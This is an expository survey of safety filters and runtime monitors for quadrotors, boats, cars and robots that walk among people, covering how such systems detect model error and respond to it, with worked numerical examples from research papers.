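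The level c cannot exceed V(x), because the vehicle must still be inside the region the level set encloses. When γ(x) falls to a chosen threshold γ₀, the safe policy takes over. A valid level set exists at that moment with probability γ₀, and if it does, the vehicle stays within its constraints forever. Even without one, the vehicle may survive, because the real disturbance need not push in the harmful direction.

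A level set contains infinitely many states, so no computer can evaluate a joint probability over all of them. Fisac and colleagues propose checking sample points instead, assuming that the disturbance cannot change abruptly between neighbouring points. The joint probability can be computed numerically for only about 25 points, for example five on each of five level sets, which is very sparse even for the quadrotor's two-dimensional state.

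The paper also suggests a lower bound that takes less computation. It treats each level set separately, so each can have its own 25 points, and keeps the highest probability. This bound can understate the probability that at least one level set is valid. If two level sets each independently have a 60% chance of being valid, that probability is 84%, but the bound is only 60%. Sampling can instead overstate the probability, since all 25 points can lie within the range while a state between two of them does not. The computed figure is therefore not a strict lower bound unless the points are dense enough.

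Even this version was too slow to run on many robots' on-board computers. The flights that used a monitor relied on the local confidence, so they tested the heuristic but not the global method.

### Two flights with the monitor

In the more instructive of the two flights, the Pelican quadrotor switched to an overly narrow range after 10 seconds. It again had to alternate between 1.5 m and 0.1 m, this time with a hand-tuned controller that continued to learn.

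When the quadrotor measured disturbances near the edge of the new range, the local confidence dropped, the filter applied the safe policy, and the quadrotor climbed. This happened several times, so it did not follow its target down to the floor. Once the better range from 20 seconds of data was ready, the filter no longer intervened for lack of confidence.

The path left the first, conservative safe set but stayed inside the fourth and final one throughout, including the time before the computer had calculated it. This is encouraging, but it is not an independent test, because the computer used measurements along the same path to calculate the final set.

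The fan experiment tested an error that no earlier data could have revealed. Fisac and colleagues flew the lighter Hummingbird quadrotor on a slow up-and-down path. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the ground, which blew sideways and slightly upwards at the vehicle. The controllers that kept the quadrotor level and in place had to work harder in the airflow, and this disturbed its vertical motion. The researchers had turned off recomputation of the safe set, so the vehicle could not learn a wider range.

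Without the monitor, the quadrotor struck the ground several times, and did so again when its path led back into the airflow. With the monitor, the local confidence fell as the quadrotor approached the disturbed region. The filter turned the quadrotor back, and it stayed clear for the rest of the flight.

Since only the monitor differed, this is convincing evidence that the monitor can prevent crashes, although Fisac and colleagues show just one flight of each kind. The conditions also favoured early detection, because the vehicle moved slowly and the airflow strengthened gradually on the way down. If a downdraught of 3 m/s² instead began abruptly at 80 cm above the floor, a vehicle falling at 2 m/s would need a metre to stop, so it would hit the floor at 0.9 m/s even if the monitor reacted instantly. A vehicle falling at 1 m/s would stop within 25 cm.

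### Discarding models that the data contradict

Another way to detect errors is to start with a set of candidate models and discard those inconsistent with the measurements. Suppose the quadrotor's motors may be worn and deliver anywhere from 80% to 100% of the modelled thrust, while gusts add at most ±0.5 m/s². In a hover, where the modelled thrust provides 9.8 m/s², the computer measures a disturbance of −1.2 m/s². The loss of thrust must therefore account for 0.7 to 1.7 m/s², which means the motors deliver between about 83% and 93% of the modelled thrust and rules out healthy motors after a single measurement.

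Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, combine this idea with robust control. At every step, their algorithm selects one set of parameters that fits all the data so far and uses a controller designed for those parameters. That controller has to tolerate only a small parameter error ρ, which may be far less than the original uncertainty. If the selection is wrong, the system may violate its requirements for a while, and each time step with a violation counts as a mistake. The total number of mistakes is at most

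M · (2γ_s·D/ρ + 1).

D is the greatest distance between any two candidates. M is the largest number of mistakes the controller could make if it always knew the parameters to within ρ. The factor γ_s, which is at least 1, measures how much the algorithm moves its selection compared with how much the data have ruled out.

The bound is finite because the selection can move only a limited total distance. The operating time therefore splits into at most 2γ_s·D/ρ + 1 stretches, with at most M mistakes in each. With D = 1, ρ = 0.1, γ_s = 2 and M = 3, the limit is 123 mistakes. The amount of uncertainty the data removes in any period also limits the number of mistakes in that period, so Ho and colleagues say the algorithm makes only informative mistakes.

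The test problem was to swing up a pendulum on a moving cart with very uncertain parameters. Across 900 settings with adversarially chosen parameters, noise and disturbances, the algorithm did only slightly worse than the best controller that knew the true model. This is a strong result for learning to control an unfamiliar machine, but a finite number of mistakes is not good enough for collision avoidance if one mistake destroys the vehicle. Ho and colleagues also bound how far the state can stray, but that bound grows exponentially with D.

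*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses the candidate models more cautiously. Its controller may choose only actions that are safe under every model the data have not yet ruled out. In the motor example, it would plan for motors at 83% until a measurement excluded that figure, whereas a controller that selects one model consistent with the data might plan for 93%. Planning for all the remaining models avoids mistakes as long as the true model is among them, but if they disagree too much, there may be no action that is safe under all of them.

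Their learning algorithm can also prioritize actions that help rule out models. For the quadrotor, a short burst of full thrust would work well, because the missing thrust grows with the commanded thrust, while the force of the gusts does not.

Both methods assume that the true model is among the candidates. If no candidate fits the measurements, that assumption is false and neither method's guarantee applies. Finding a candidate that fits does not prove the assumption true, because a wrong model can fit all the data from the states a vehicle has visited.

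### Limits on how fast the disturbance changes

If a motor breaks in mid-flight, the model error depends on time instead of the state. *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (Rober, Mahesh and colleagues, 2023) estimates the disturbance from a moving window of recent measurements. The method assumes that the disturbance's mean and spread can each change by no more than a fixed amount per time step. It uses the current estimate and those limits to calculate a region that contains every position the vehicle could reach in the next few seconds. If the region overlaps with an obstacle, the vehicle is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

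In a simulation, a small boat had to follow a straight line at 0.5 m/s without straying more than 0.5 m to either side. When both thrusters lost half their effect, the predicted regions first grew, then settled around the boat's slower motion without ever reaching the forbidden area. When only the right thruster failed, the boat veered right, and the predicted regions soon overlapped the forbidden area, correctly signaling danger.

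The researchers repeated the test with equal failures on a real boat, a Clearpath Heron. It travelled at 1 m/s on about 40% of its thruster power until they cut the thrusters to 30% of the commanded output. The controller then raised its command to the maximum, but the boat managed only 0.7 m/s, so the predicted regions shrank towards it. Calculating 20 of these regions, covering the next 8 seconds, took about a millisecond on average, so computing time was not an obstacle, unlike in the Hamilton-Jacobi game.

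The theorem behind the method also assumes that the current estimates of the mean and spread are accurate. They are unreliable just after a sudden thruster failure, when the guarantee is most needed, because the window still contains measurements from before the failure. In the simulation, the thrusters failed at t = 4 and the estimate had settled by t = 12. The regions grew in between, which helped, but the proof does not cover that period.

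Estimating the disturbance faster does not eliminate the estimation error. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) derives an error bound for a *disturbance observer*, a program that continuously estimates the disturbance from the commands and the resulting motion. One part of the bound is the disturbance's assumed maximum rate of change divided by the observer's speed setting. If the disturbance can change by 2 m/s² per second and the speed setting is 10 per second, this part is 0.2 m/s², and a faster observer reduces it. Another part comes from errors in the observer's model, and greater speed does not remove it.

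### Checking compliance with a verified model

Computer scientists who prove software correct have developed a different kind of monitor. Their proofs cover a mathematical model of both the control program and the physical system, so they apply to the real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a theorem prover to turn the verified model into arithmetic conditions that a computer can check during operation. If the conditions hold, the observed step is provably one the model allows.

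The running example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose it holds 10 litres, contains 9.5, and has a controller that sets the inflow at least once per second. The verified model allows an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second, since anything more could overfill the tank before the controller next adjusts it. A *controller monitor* rejects a command of 0.8 litres per second before the valve moves. Checking only whether the tank is over the limit would detect an overflow too late to prevent it.

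A *model monitor* compares the measured result with the model's prediction. If the controller chose a flow of 0.3 litres per second, the tank should contain 9.8 litres one second later, with a tolerance of 0.05 litres. A reading of 9.9 litres shows that the physical model is wrong, and a verified fallback action takes over.

But by then the deviation has already happened, and if the water was near the rim, the tank could have overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a *prediction monitor*, which allows in advance for a limited deviation. If the real inflow can exceed the command by up to 0.1 litres per second, the prediction monitor permits a command of at most 0.4 instead of 0.5. If the deviation stays within that limit, the tank is still safe when the model monitor detects it. Without a limit on the deviation, the fallback isn't guaranteed to keep the tank safe.

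These conditions have exact proofs, but they give only a yes-or-no answer. A measured disturbance of −1.43 m/s² would pass a compliance check with limits of ±1.47 m/s², even though it lowered the Bayesian confidence to 0.82. The compliance check has the advantage of needing no probability distribution.

Sensor errors complicate the check, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) explain in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. The true state is hidden, so the computer has to determine whether some state within the error limits could explain the readings. A wider tolerance prevents false alarms but lets larger deviations pass. The paper also proves when a fallback can keep the system safe. A bad command does no harm if the fallback replaces it before it reaches the motors. The fallback cannot undo a physical deviation, and the theorem for that case assumes that it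 acts from the moment the deviation begins.

### Starting from distrust

All these monitors accept a model until measurements provide evidence against it. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) presents a controller that uses a control barrier function with a safety margin for model error. This controller instead starts with a wide margin that the designer already knows to be sufficient, and adopts a smaller one only after collecting enough evidence for it.

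At each step, the computer measures how far the barrier function fell below the model's prediction. It keeps a running score for each candidate margin, starting at 1. In one example, the score rises by 5% when the shortfall is within the margin and falls by 45% when it exceeds the margin. The computer certifies a margin when its score reaches 20. This takes 62 steps if the shortfall never exceeds the margin, and each time it does, the score loses the gain from about 12 steps.

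If the true probability of a miss is 10% or more at every step, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This holds however often the computer checks the score. It also holds when the measurements are not independent, which matters for a moving robot because its successive measurements depend on one another and on the controller's choices.

A certificate shows only that the risk was below 10% at some unknown time in the past. In Trakas and colleagues' simulated stock prices, a margin was certified on day 725, but its risk later rose above the limit again. To rely on a certificate now, the controller needs a known bound on how fast the risk can rise as the state, the command and the disturbance change. When that bound no longer justifies any smaller margin, the controller returns to the wide one.

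In a simulated maze, a wheeled robot had to keep the probability of violating its barrier condition below 30% at each step. The new method never exceeded this limit, while two existing methods that control only the long-run average exceeded it at some point in 65.5% and 99.5% of runs. The robot's gain depended heavily on prior knowledge of how fast the risk could rise. With crude limits on that rate, the average margin was 97% of the original. With tighter limits it fell to 52%, and the robot finished in 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4.

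### The monitor is a model too

A monitor also depends on assumptions, and nothing checks those. The Bayesian monitor's most important assumption is the *kernel*, which determines how strongly a measurement at one state influences the estimate at another. According to *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021), badly chosen kernel settings can produce overconfident error bounds that are unsuitable for safety-critical use.

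In an example using the earlier figures, the vehicle measures zero disturbance at a height of 1 m and takes no measurements near the floor. If the program assumes that errors stay similar over 0.3 m, the 95% range at 10 cm above the floor remains ±1.47 m/s². If it assumes that they stay similar over 1 m, the range shrinks to ±1.16 m/s².

Fisac and colleagues refit these settings whenever they compute a new range but keep them fixed in between, because refitting takes too long. With fixed settings, the updated standard deviation depends only on where the vehicle took its measurements, not on the values it measured. A reading of −4 m/s² would be nearly five standard deviations from the process's prediction. It would reduce the confidence at that state to practically zero but leave it at 0.95 a metre away, although an engineer who saw that reading would doubt the settings everywhere.

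Measurement noise can also make the monitor unreliable. If each velocity reading can be off by 1 cm/s, the acceleration calculated over 20 milliseconds can be off by 1 m/s², enough to cause false alarms or hide a real error. A longer interval reduces this error but delays detection, and a vehicle falling at 2 m/s drops 40 cm in 0.2 seconds. The Gaussian process accounts for noise that varies independently between readings, but it cannot distinguish a constant sensor bias from a disturbance.

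Old data can also delay the response to a sudden change. Suppose the quadrotor has taken 20 readings of zero at the same altitude and speed when someone switches on a fan, and every later reading there is −3 m/s². The process treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the state, so it averages the old readings with the new. With the settings above and a threshold of 0.9, the exact calculation needs 18 new readings before the filter intervenes. If the computer keeps the original standard deviation of 0.75 m/s², as Fisac and colleagues did in their flights, four are enough. This simplification, made for convenience, may therefore have helped the monitor respond much faster.

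One suggestion is to add time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements gradually lose influence. This works for conditions that change slowly, but the designer also has to choose how quickly old data should fade.

The monitor has no measurements from regions the vehicle has never visited. Its local confidence there is the coverage the designer chose for the range (95% in the flight tests), however narrow that range is. When the Pelican adopted the range it had learned from 10 seconds of flight, its confidence returned to 95% everywhere, including where the range was wrong, and fell again only after new measurements.

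Monitors are still useful despite this objection, because a crash requires both a wrong range and a monitor that misses the error. In both flights, the measurements revealed the problem in time. But the two failures are not independent when the same Gaussian process supplies both the range and the confidence in it. If its length scale is too long, the range is too narrow and the monitor is too slow to detect the error. A compliance check with limits set by an engineer, or a test that doesn't use the kernel, could catch errors that the Gaussian process misses.

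## What can a system do once it doubts its model?

A system that has detected an error in its model can respond in three ways. The fastest is to apply the safe policy it already has, which takes one table lookup. It can also switch to a more cautious analysis that the designer prepared in advance, which takes another lookup and an estimate of the new conditions. The slowest is to recompute the safe set, so the system has to protect the vehicle with one of the faster responses until the new set is ready.

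### The emergency action

When confidence in the model drops too low, Fisac and colleagues' controller applies the command that raises the safety value V fastest, rather than the smallest correction that would keep V from falling. The smallest correction is enough only for disturbances inside the assumed range. If the disturbance is larger, that correction may let V fall where a stronger command would have prevented it.

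For a falling quadrotor the two rules give the same command, because only full thrust keeps V from falling against the worst assumed disturbance. A barrier-function filter lets V fall at a limited rate, so it can make a smaller correction, which is dangerous if the disturbance is larger than assumed. Suppose the monitor intervenes when the vehicle is at 1.07 m and falling at 2 m/s, so that V is 0.5 m for the ±1.5 m/s² range, but the real disturbance is a downward pull of 3 m/s². With the settings from the earlier example, the filter would accept any command that gives an upward acceleration of at least 0.6 m/s² before the disturbance acts. With only that much thrust, the vehicle would accelerate downwards at 2.4 m/s². Immediate full thrust would stop it 7 cm above the floor, so there is almost no time to start with less.

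An obvious objection is that the emergency command comes from the model that has just failed. How serious this is depends on the kind of error. In the model of Fisac and colleagues, the effects of the command and the disturbance add together, so V changes at the rate

∇V·g(x, u) + ∇V·h(d),

where g is the known motion under command u and h is the effect of the disturbance. The command appears only in the first term. For a given gradient ∇V, the command that makes this term largest is therefore the best one against every disturbance, including those outside the range. A wrong range can spoil the choice only by changing the gradient. For the falling quadrotor, more upward velocity raises V whatever D the designer assumed below 5 m/s², so full thrust is right even if the range was badly wrong.

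The objection is stronger when the best action depends on the uncertain quantity. Whether a driver sliding towards the edge of a road should brake or steer may depend on how much the tyres grip. The objection is strongest when the model is wrong about the controls, because then g is wrong too. If one of the quadrotor's rotors has stopped, full thrust on the other three would tip it over.

### Why a series of constant bounds is unsafe

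A designer can compute several safety values before the flight, one for each size of disturbance, and let the filter use whichever fits the latest measurement. Each value is correct if the disturbance stays within its bound forever, but the vehicle may fly into stronger wind.

Suppose a downdraught starts at a height of 1 m and strengthens steadily to 4 m/s² at the floor. The quadrotor descends at 1.5 m/s and measures the wind perfectly at every moment. At 42 cm it measures a pull of 2.3 m/s², which leaves 2.7 m/s² for braking, so it needs exactly 42 cm to stop. The filter applies full thrust. Its safety values are all correct for a uniform wind, but the pull keeps growing as the vehicle descends, and it hits the floor at 0.84 m/s.

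Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, solve this problem by treating a disturbance that varies over space as one that grows over time. Their method, SPACE2TIME, works as follows:

1. The designer bounds how fast the disturbance can grow along any path. This is its greatest change per metre times the system's greatest speed. In the example it is 4 m/s² per metre times 1.5 m/s, or 6 m/s² per second.
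2. Before the flight, a computer solves a game in which the disturbance limit grows at a fixed rate until it reaches a known maximum d_max. The vehicle has to reach a refuge by then without a collision. The refuge is a set of states in which some controller can keep the vehicle even under d_max. The computer repeats this for several growth rates.
3. During the flight, the system estimates the present disturbance d and its growth rate r, and calculates the time left until the disturbance could reach its maximum, t = (d_max − d)/r.
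4. The filter looks up the safety value for that rate and that time, and changes the task controller's command as little as the barrier condition allows.

In the downdraught, any hover above the floor can serve as the refuge, since the motors can overcome even the maximum pull of 4 m/s². At 84 cm the pull is 0.64 m/s², and it could reach its maximum in 0.56 seconds. Full thrust can just bring the vehicle to a hover in that time, even as the pull grows. The table compares this with the alternatives, assuming each filter switches to full thrust at the last moment its own analysis allows.

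| Filter | Starts braking at (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switches between constant bounds | 0.42 | Hits the floor at 0.84 m/s |
| Knows the wind at every height | 0.54 | Stops just at the floor |
| SPACE2TIME | 0.84 | Stops at 0.54 m |
| Assumes 4 m/s² everywhere | 1.13 | Stops at 0.90 m |

SPACE2TIME brakes earlier than necessary because it assumes that the pull keeps growing at 6 m/s² per second, whereas a vehicle that slows down meets the stronger wind more gradually.

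The designer could always use the greatest possible growth rate, which is provably safe if the bounds are right but very cautious. Tonkens and colleagues instead assume that the recently measured rate will continue. This lets the drone fly closer to obstacles in calm air but gives up some of the guarantee. If the drone enters a region where the wind strengthens faster than it has so far, the filter will have overestimated the time left.

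### Tests in a simulated and a model city

In the simulation, a drone had to visit goals above and between three buildings, in wind that was stronger closer to the ground. The safe refuge was a corridor above the rooftops. The controller ran 40 times a second but received wind measurements only four times a second, so the drone, at its speed limit of 1.9 m/s, could move almost half a metre between measurements. With each method, the drone flew 50 trajectories of ten goals each in randomly varied wind.

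| Method | Trajectories with a violation | Average closest distance to the goals (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bounds, values computed on a grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Constant bounds, learned values | 90% | 1.19 |
| Greatest disturbance assumed everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
| SPACE2TIME, values computed on a grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| SPACE2TIME, learned values | 34% | 1.02 |

With values computed on a grid, SPACE2TIME was nearly as safe as the worst-case filter and came much closer to the goals. The worst-case filter often kept the drone in the safe region where it started. When SPACE2TIME used values from a neural network, a third of the trajectories still ended in a violation. Tonkens and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned values, since many of the violations happened outside the windy areas. The grid-based result supports this explanation because it used the same method in the same city.

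In the hardware test, small Crazyflie drones flew among towers of stacked boxes. The model had six state variables plus the two growth rates, which was too large for a grid, so both filters used learned values. SPACE2TIME kept the drone safe in all five flights, while the drone crashed in four of five flights with the filter that switched between constant bounds.

In these flights, software added artificial wind to the drone's velocity measurements, because real fans produced wind with such an abrupt edge that it destabilised the drone, and the researchers could not measure the airflow reliably without a dedicated sensor. The flights therefore test the method under smooth changes, not at an abrupt edge, where a recently measured growth rate is least reliable for predicting what comes next.

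SPACE2TIME is even more cautious when the wind has several components, because it describes them all by a single time, set by whichever component could reach its maximum first. A drone in a strong but steady side wind and a weak but growing downdraught therefore gets only as much time as the worst combination allows.

### One certificate for many road conditions

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of a prepared family of analyses to a car near the limit of its grip. They trained one neural network to approximate the safety value for many combinations of road and surface. Its inputs are the car's state, the shape of the road boundaries up to 254 m ahead, the friction coefficient μ between tyres and road, and a scale for the disturbance. If the road turns out slippery, the filter can enter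 a lower μ and get a new safety value without retraining.

The car's state has eight variables, including its speed, sideways slip, steering angle and drive force. A grid with only 30 points per variable would have 656 billion points. At every update, the filter tests 129 candidate commands in the model and keeps those whose predicted next state has a high enough safety value. It then picks the one closest to the driver's request. If no candidate qualifies, a recovery policy trained together with the network takes over.

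A safety value trained for one friction coefficient works badly at others. In simulations on familiar tracks, one trained only for μ = 0.92 had no violations at that friction, but the car left the track in every run at μ = 0.4 and 0.6, a third of runs at 1.2, and more than half at 1.6 and 2.0. The network with μ as an input had no violations at any of these coefficients, as long as the filter gave it the true μ. It was at most 2% slower than networks trained for each surface.

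The filter does not estimate μ, so Sahin and colleagues also tested it with wrong values. With a true coefficient of 0.92, errors of about 0.1 in either direction did no harm. An estimate 0.2 too low led to violations in 40% of runs, and one 0.2 too high led to violations in 43%. With an error of 0.3 in either direction, about 90% of runs failed.

Overestimating the grip is dangerous because the filter then intervenes too late. Less obviously, underestimating it can also cause failures, which supports the objection about emergency actions. A filter that assumes too little grip intervenes more often, but its commands are wrong for the actual car, and Sahin and colleagues found that these commands can push it off the track. On a slippery surface, however, underestimating the grip caused fewer violations than overestimating it. With a true μ of 0.72, an estimate of 0.92 caused violations in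 73% of runs, while an estimate of 0.52 caused them in only 17%.

As a simple precaution, a system can evaluate the safety value for a band of friction coefficients around its estimate and use the lowest result. With a band of ±10%, there were no violations, and the average speed on unfamiliar tracks at μ = 0.92 fell from 13.07 to 12.66 m/s.

The researchers then tested the filter in a full-size electric car on a closed track. A professional driver tried to steer the car out of its lane, and the filter prevented this in every session, at accelerations of up to about 1 g. It also did so when the researchers deliberately entered wrong friction coefficients of 0.80, 0.85 and 1.00, when the surface's estimated value was 0.92. In simulation the filter first failed at 0.72 and 1.12, which they did not try on the car. All sessions took place on dry pavement. The results are strong evidence that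 such a filter can run on a real car, but weaker evidence that it can handle a sudden change of grip, because no session included one. Sahin and colleagues call the learned certificate uncertified. The constraint also covers only the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel can leave the lane without violating it.

### Repairing the safety value

If none of the prepared analyses fits, the system has to compute a new one. It can start from the existing safety value and correct it while the robot operates, as in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's methods, RefineCBF, applies the safety game's update rule to every grid point, using the new disturbance range or the new obstacles.

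A faster method, HJ-Patch, updates only points near the edge of the safe set. It starts with a list of these points and lowers the value wherever the controller can no longer keep it from falling. It removes points from the list if their values do not change. When a point's value does change, the method adds its neighbours near the edge to the list, because their gradients depend on that value. The repair is complete when the list is empty. HJ-Patch saves the most computation when the model error is local, such as an airflow that affects only one corner of the room.

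HJ-Patch finds the largest controlled invariant set inside the old safe set, so it can only shrink the set and cannot make use of better conditions. RefineCBF can enlarge the set, but it may wrongly label some states as safe before it converges. A third version therefore first shrinks the set until it is invariant, then lets it grow. In both HJ-Patch and this third version, the number of wrongly labelled states never increases between iterations while conditions stay the same.

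The hardware test resembled the fan experiment of Fisac and colleagues, except that the quadcopter had to fly through the airflow instead of avoiding it, passing through a narrow gap with a fan inside. It succeeded in 9 of 10 flights with the updated safety value and hit the wall every time with a safety value that assumed no wind. A simulated flow sensor reported the fan, and the researchers had fitted the disturbance ranges for different fan speeds beforehand, so the computer did not have to work out the strength of the wind. The experiment shows that the repair was fast enough once the right range was available.

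The hardware versions updated the safety value two to five times a second, on systems with up to four state variables. At 2 m/s, a robot moves 40 cm to 1 m between updates. In a simulation with a wheeled robot that discovered obstacles as it drove, HJ-Patch avoided collisions in 9 of 10 runs. A delay in sending two successive updates may explain the one failure.

Even an instant repair cannot protect a robot that is already in a state the new analysis classes as unsafe, as Tonkens and colleagues state explicitly. Suppose the quadrotor is at a height of 70 cm and falling at 2 m/s when its assumed range widens from ±1.5 to ±3 m/s². The distance it must allow for stopping grows from 57 cm to a metre. The repaired value correctly shows that no command can guarantee the vehicle will stop in time.

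### Recomputing at every control step

Recomputing the whole safe set has become much faster. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver that runs on a single workstation graphics card, where it solves a standard pursuit problem with three state variables 112 times a second and one with four variables 61 times a second. On an embedded computer that a robot could carry, the rates are 35 and 19 times a second.

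These figures are for coarse grids, with 51 points per variable in the three-variable problem and 31 in the other. If 31 points covered the 2.8 m height of the quadrotor room, they would be more than 9 cm apart, a wide spacing for a vehicle that should hover at 10 cm. With 101 and 51 points per variable, the rates on the workstation drop to 9.8 and 4.5 per second. The speed also depends on less precise arithmetic, which changes the classification of up to 0.1% of the grid points in the four-variable problems. Weekly and Bayen therefore advise treating a thin band at the edge of the set as uncertain.

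Four variables remain the practical limit. The solver reduces the computation per grid point but not the number of points, so the eight-variable car problem is still far too large to solve. For the altitude and velocity of a single quadrotor, however, the two-second wait in the Pelican flights is no longer necessary. Weekly and Bayen solved several two-variable problems, on grids of 40,000 points, in 7 to 14 milliseconds.

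Weekly and Bayen demonstrated the solver in a simulation of six quadcopters fighting wildfires in shifting wind. Ten times a second, the computer worked out which vehicle could reach each place first. The calculation therefore fits into a running control loop, but the wind was known and the result only determined which vehicle to send. A more relevant test, which they leave to future work, would compare a safety filter that recomputes its set with filters that use precomputed or learned values, on the same robot, while the disturbance changes.

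### What faster computation cannot supply

A solver needs a disturbance range as its input, and if that range is wrong, solving faster doesn't correct the safe set. The Pelican's safe set was too large because it was based on only 10 seconds of data. Recomputing it 100 times a second from the same data would not have made it smaller, but another 10 seconds of measurements helped. In the newer tests, researchers supplied this information themselves, by fitting the fan's disturbance ranges in advance or identifying the track's friction.

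Correcting the safety calculation does not give the vehicle more thrust. If the motors are too weak to counter the real disturbance, the correct safe set is empty, and if the vehicle is already too low, finding the correct safety value will not save it. This is a good reason to intervene while V is still well above zero, even though the intervention may prove unnecessary.

The third requirement is a refuge that is safe under the real dynamics. In SPACE2TIME, the corridor above the rooftops must remain safe under the greatest possible disturbance. If the wind there can exceed d_max, the filter may lead the drone out of a sheltered street into air it cannot handle. Simulations and flights with a known maximum disturbance cannot test the assumption that real wind stays within d_max.

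The retreat in the experiment of Fisac and colleagues also worked partly because the fan was on the floor. The command that moved the quadrotor away from the floor therefore also moved it out of the airflow. If the fan had hung from the ceiling and blown downwards, a quadrotor near the floor would have followed its safety value and climbed into an increasingly strong downdraught. The safety value represents the distance to the floor and ceiling under the assumed range, not where the model is wrong. A controller could use the confidence estimates to choose its direction of retreat, but the filter uses them only to decide when to intervene.

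### When the filter keeps interrupting

An emergency action that works can still prevent the system from doing its job. Under Fisac and colleagues' rule, the task controller regains control as soon as confidence recovers and V is positive. This can happen because the vehicle has moved to a state with a higher V, because it has left the region where the model was wrong, or because new measurements support the model. In the first two cases, nothing has changed in the region, so confidence drops again when the task controller heads back towards its target, and the cycle repeats.

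The Pelican went through several such cycles before it had a better range. In the fan experiment, staying out of the airflow was the right outcome for safety, but the quadrotor therefore collected little data where its model was least certain. More generally, a robot cannot learn that a region is harmless if its safety filter keeps it away.

Overrides also slow *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from the results of their own commands, like the one in the Pelican's first flight. A designer could use an algorithm that also learns from other controllers' commands, but if overrides were frequent, most of its data would still be about emergency manoeuvres.

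A fixed fallback can halt the task. Tonkens and colleagues simulated a quadcopter whose goal lay behind an obstacle and whose camera could see only part of the space. One filter allowed a command only if the quadcopter could still brake to a hover within the visible free space. This prevented a collision but left the quadcopter stuck in front of the obstacle. A second filter, RefineCBF, took the quadcopter's full motion into account and steered it upwards as it approached at speed. From there the camera could see more free space, so the safe set grew and the quadcopter reached its goal.

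The task controller can also help. In the flight through the fan's airflow, it aimed for the point nearest the final goal where the vehicle could safely hover under the current analysis, and it updated that point when the safe set expanded.

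## How is this done when the part that is hard to model is a person?

Nobody has an equation for where a person will step next. The physical limits on walking are well known, so an engineer can work out everywhere a walking person could be in two seconds. But people use very little of that range, and a robot that prepares for all of it may never reach its destination.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a small quadcopter that has to cross a room while someone is walking in it. The room is 3.66 m square, the person walks at about 1 m/s, and the quadcopter flies at up to 0.25 m/s. It must stay out of a square with 30 cm sides centred on the person, at any altitude. If the person is treated as the opponent in the safety game, the safe set is empty, meaning that there is no position from which the quadcopter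 can guarantee avoiding them. The person can walk from the middle of the room to any corner in 2.6 seconds, and the quadcopter can fly only 65 cm in that time. This analysis allows for a person who chases the quadcopter, which hardly anyone crossing a room would do.

In a dense crowd, a planner that ignores how people make room for a robot ends up rejecting every way forward (*TASC*, 2026). Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. It also happens on roads. In an example from Bajcsy's lecture *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, a self-driving car with a worst-case safety filter gives up a merge even though the other driver is yielding.

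Trusting a prediction can go wrong in the opposite way. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) shows a case in which the quadcopter predicted that the person would walk straight to a known destination. The person stepped around spilled coffee that the quadcopter could not detect, but the quadcopter kept predicting a straight line, and the two collided.

### Confidence as a number the robot can update

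Fisac and colleagues keep the prediction but let the robot adjust how far it relies on it. Their model gives each action u that a person in state x could take a score Q(x, u), and assumes that people choose actions with higher scores more often:

P(u | x) = exp(β·Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β·Q(x, u′)),

where the sum runs over all possible actions u′. For someone walking to a known goal, Q is minus the length of the step minus the distance that remains afterwards, so the best step goes straight towards the goal.

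The number β sets how strongly the score influences the choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at a very large β the person almost always takes the highest-scoring one. Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as *model confidence*. A person who walks around a spill is behaving sensibly, and looks irrational only if the robot's model leaves out the spill.

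After each observed action, the robot applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the weight of each β by the probability of the action under that β, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, suppose a person can step either 1 m towards a distant goal or 1 m sideways, and the sideways step scores about 1 lower. The robot considers only two values of β and starts with equal weight on both.

| Action | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 |
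|---|---|---|
| Step towards the goal | 0.99995 | 0.512 |
| Step sideways | 0.00005 | 0.488 |

One sideways step cuts the weight on β = 10 from 0.5 to about 0.0001. A step towards the goal is only about twice as likely under β = 10 as under β = 0.05, so it takes about 14 such steps to make the weights equal again. The robot therefore becomes cautious after one unexpected step and less cautious only gradually, which makes sense when a collision is far worse than a detour.

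A long record of predictable behaviour causes trouble, however. After 60 steps towards the goal, the weight on β = 10 is so close to 1 that it takes five sideways steps to bring it below half. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the weights drift back towards equality between observations, so that old steps count for less. Bajcsy writes this smoothing as

new weight = (1 − ε) · old weight + ε · initial weight,

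where ε is the assumed chance that the model's reliability has been drawn afresh since the last step. With ε at 5% (an invented figure), the weight on β = 10 can't exceed 97.5% before a new observation, and a single sideways step always cuts it below 0.4%. Recovery is faster too, and takes five expected steps instead of 14.

The real system used about ten values of β and many walking directions. To predict several seconds ahead, it applied the action probabilities step by step for each β, then averaged the forecasts using each β's weight. The forecast is a narrow band towards the goal when β is high and spreads in all directions when β is low.

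The robot can also estimate the goal and β together, with one weight for each combination. If a person turns from the door towards a window that is on the robot's list of goals, the weight moves to the window and confidence can stay high. If the person heads for something not on the list, every goal fits badly and the weight moves to low values of β.

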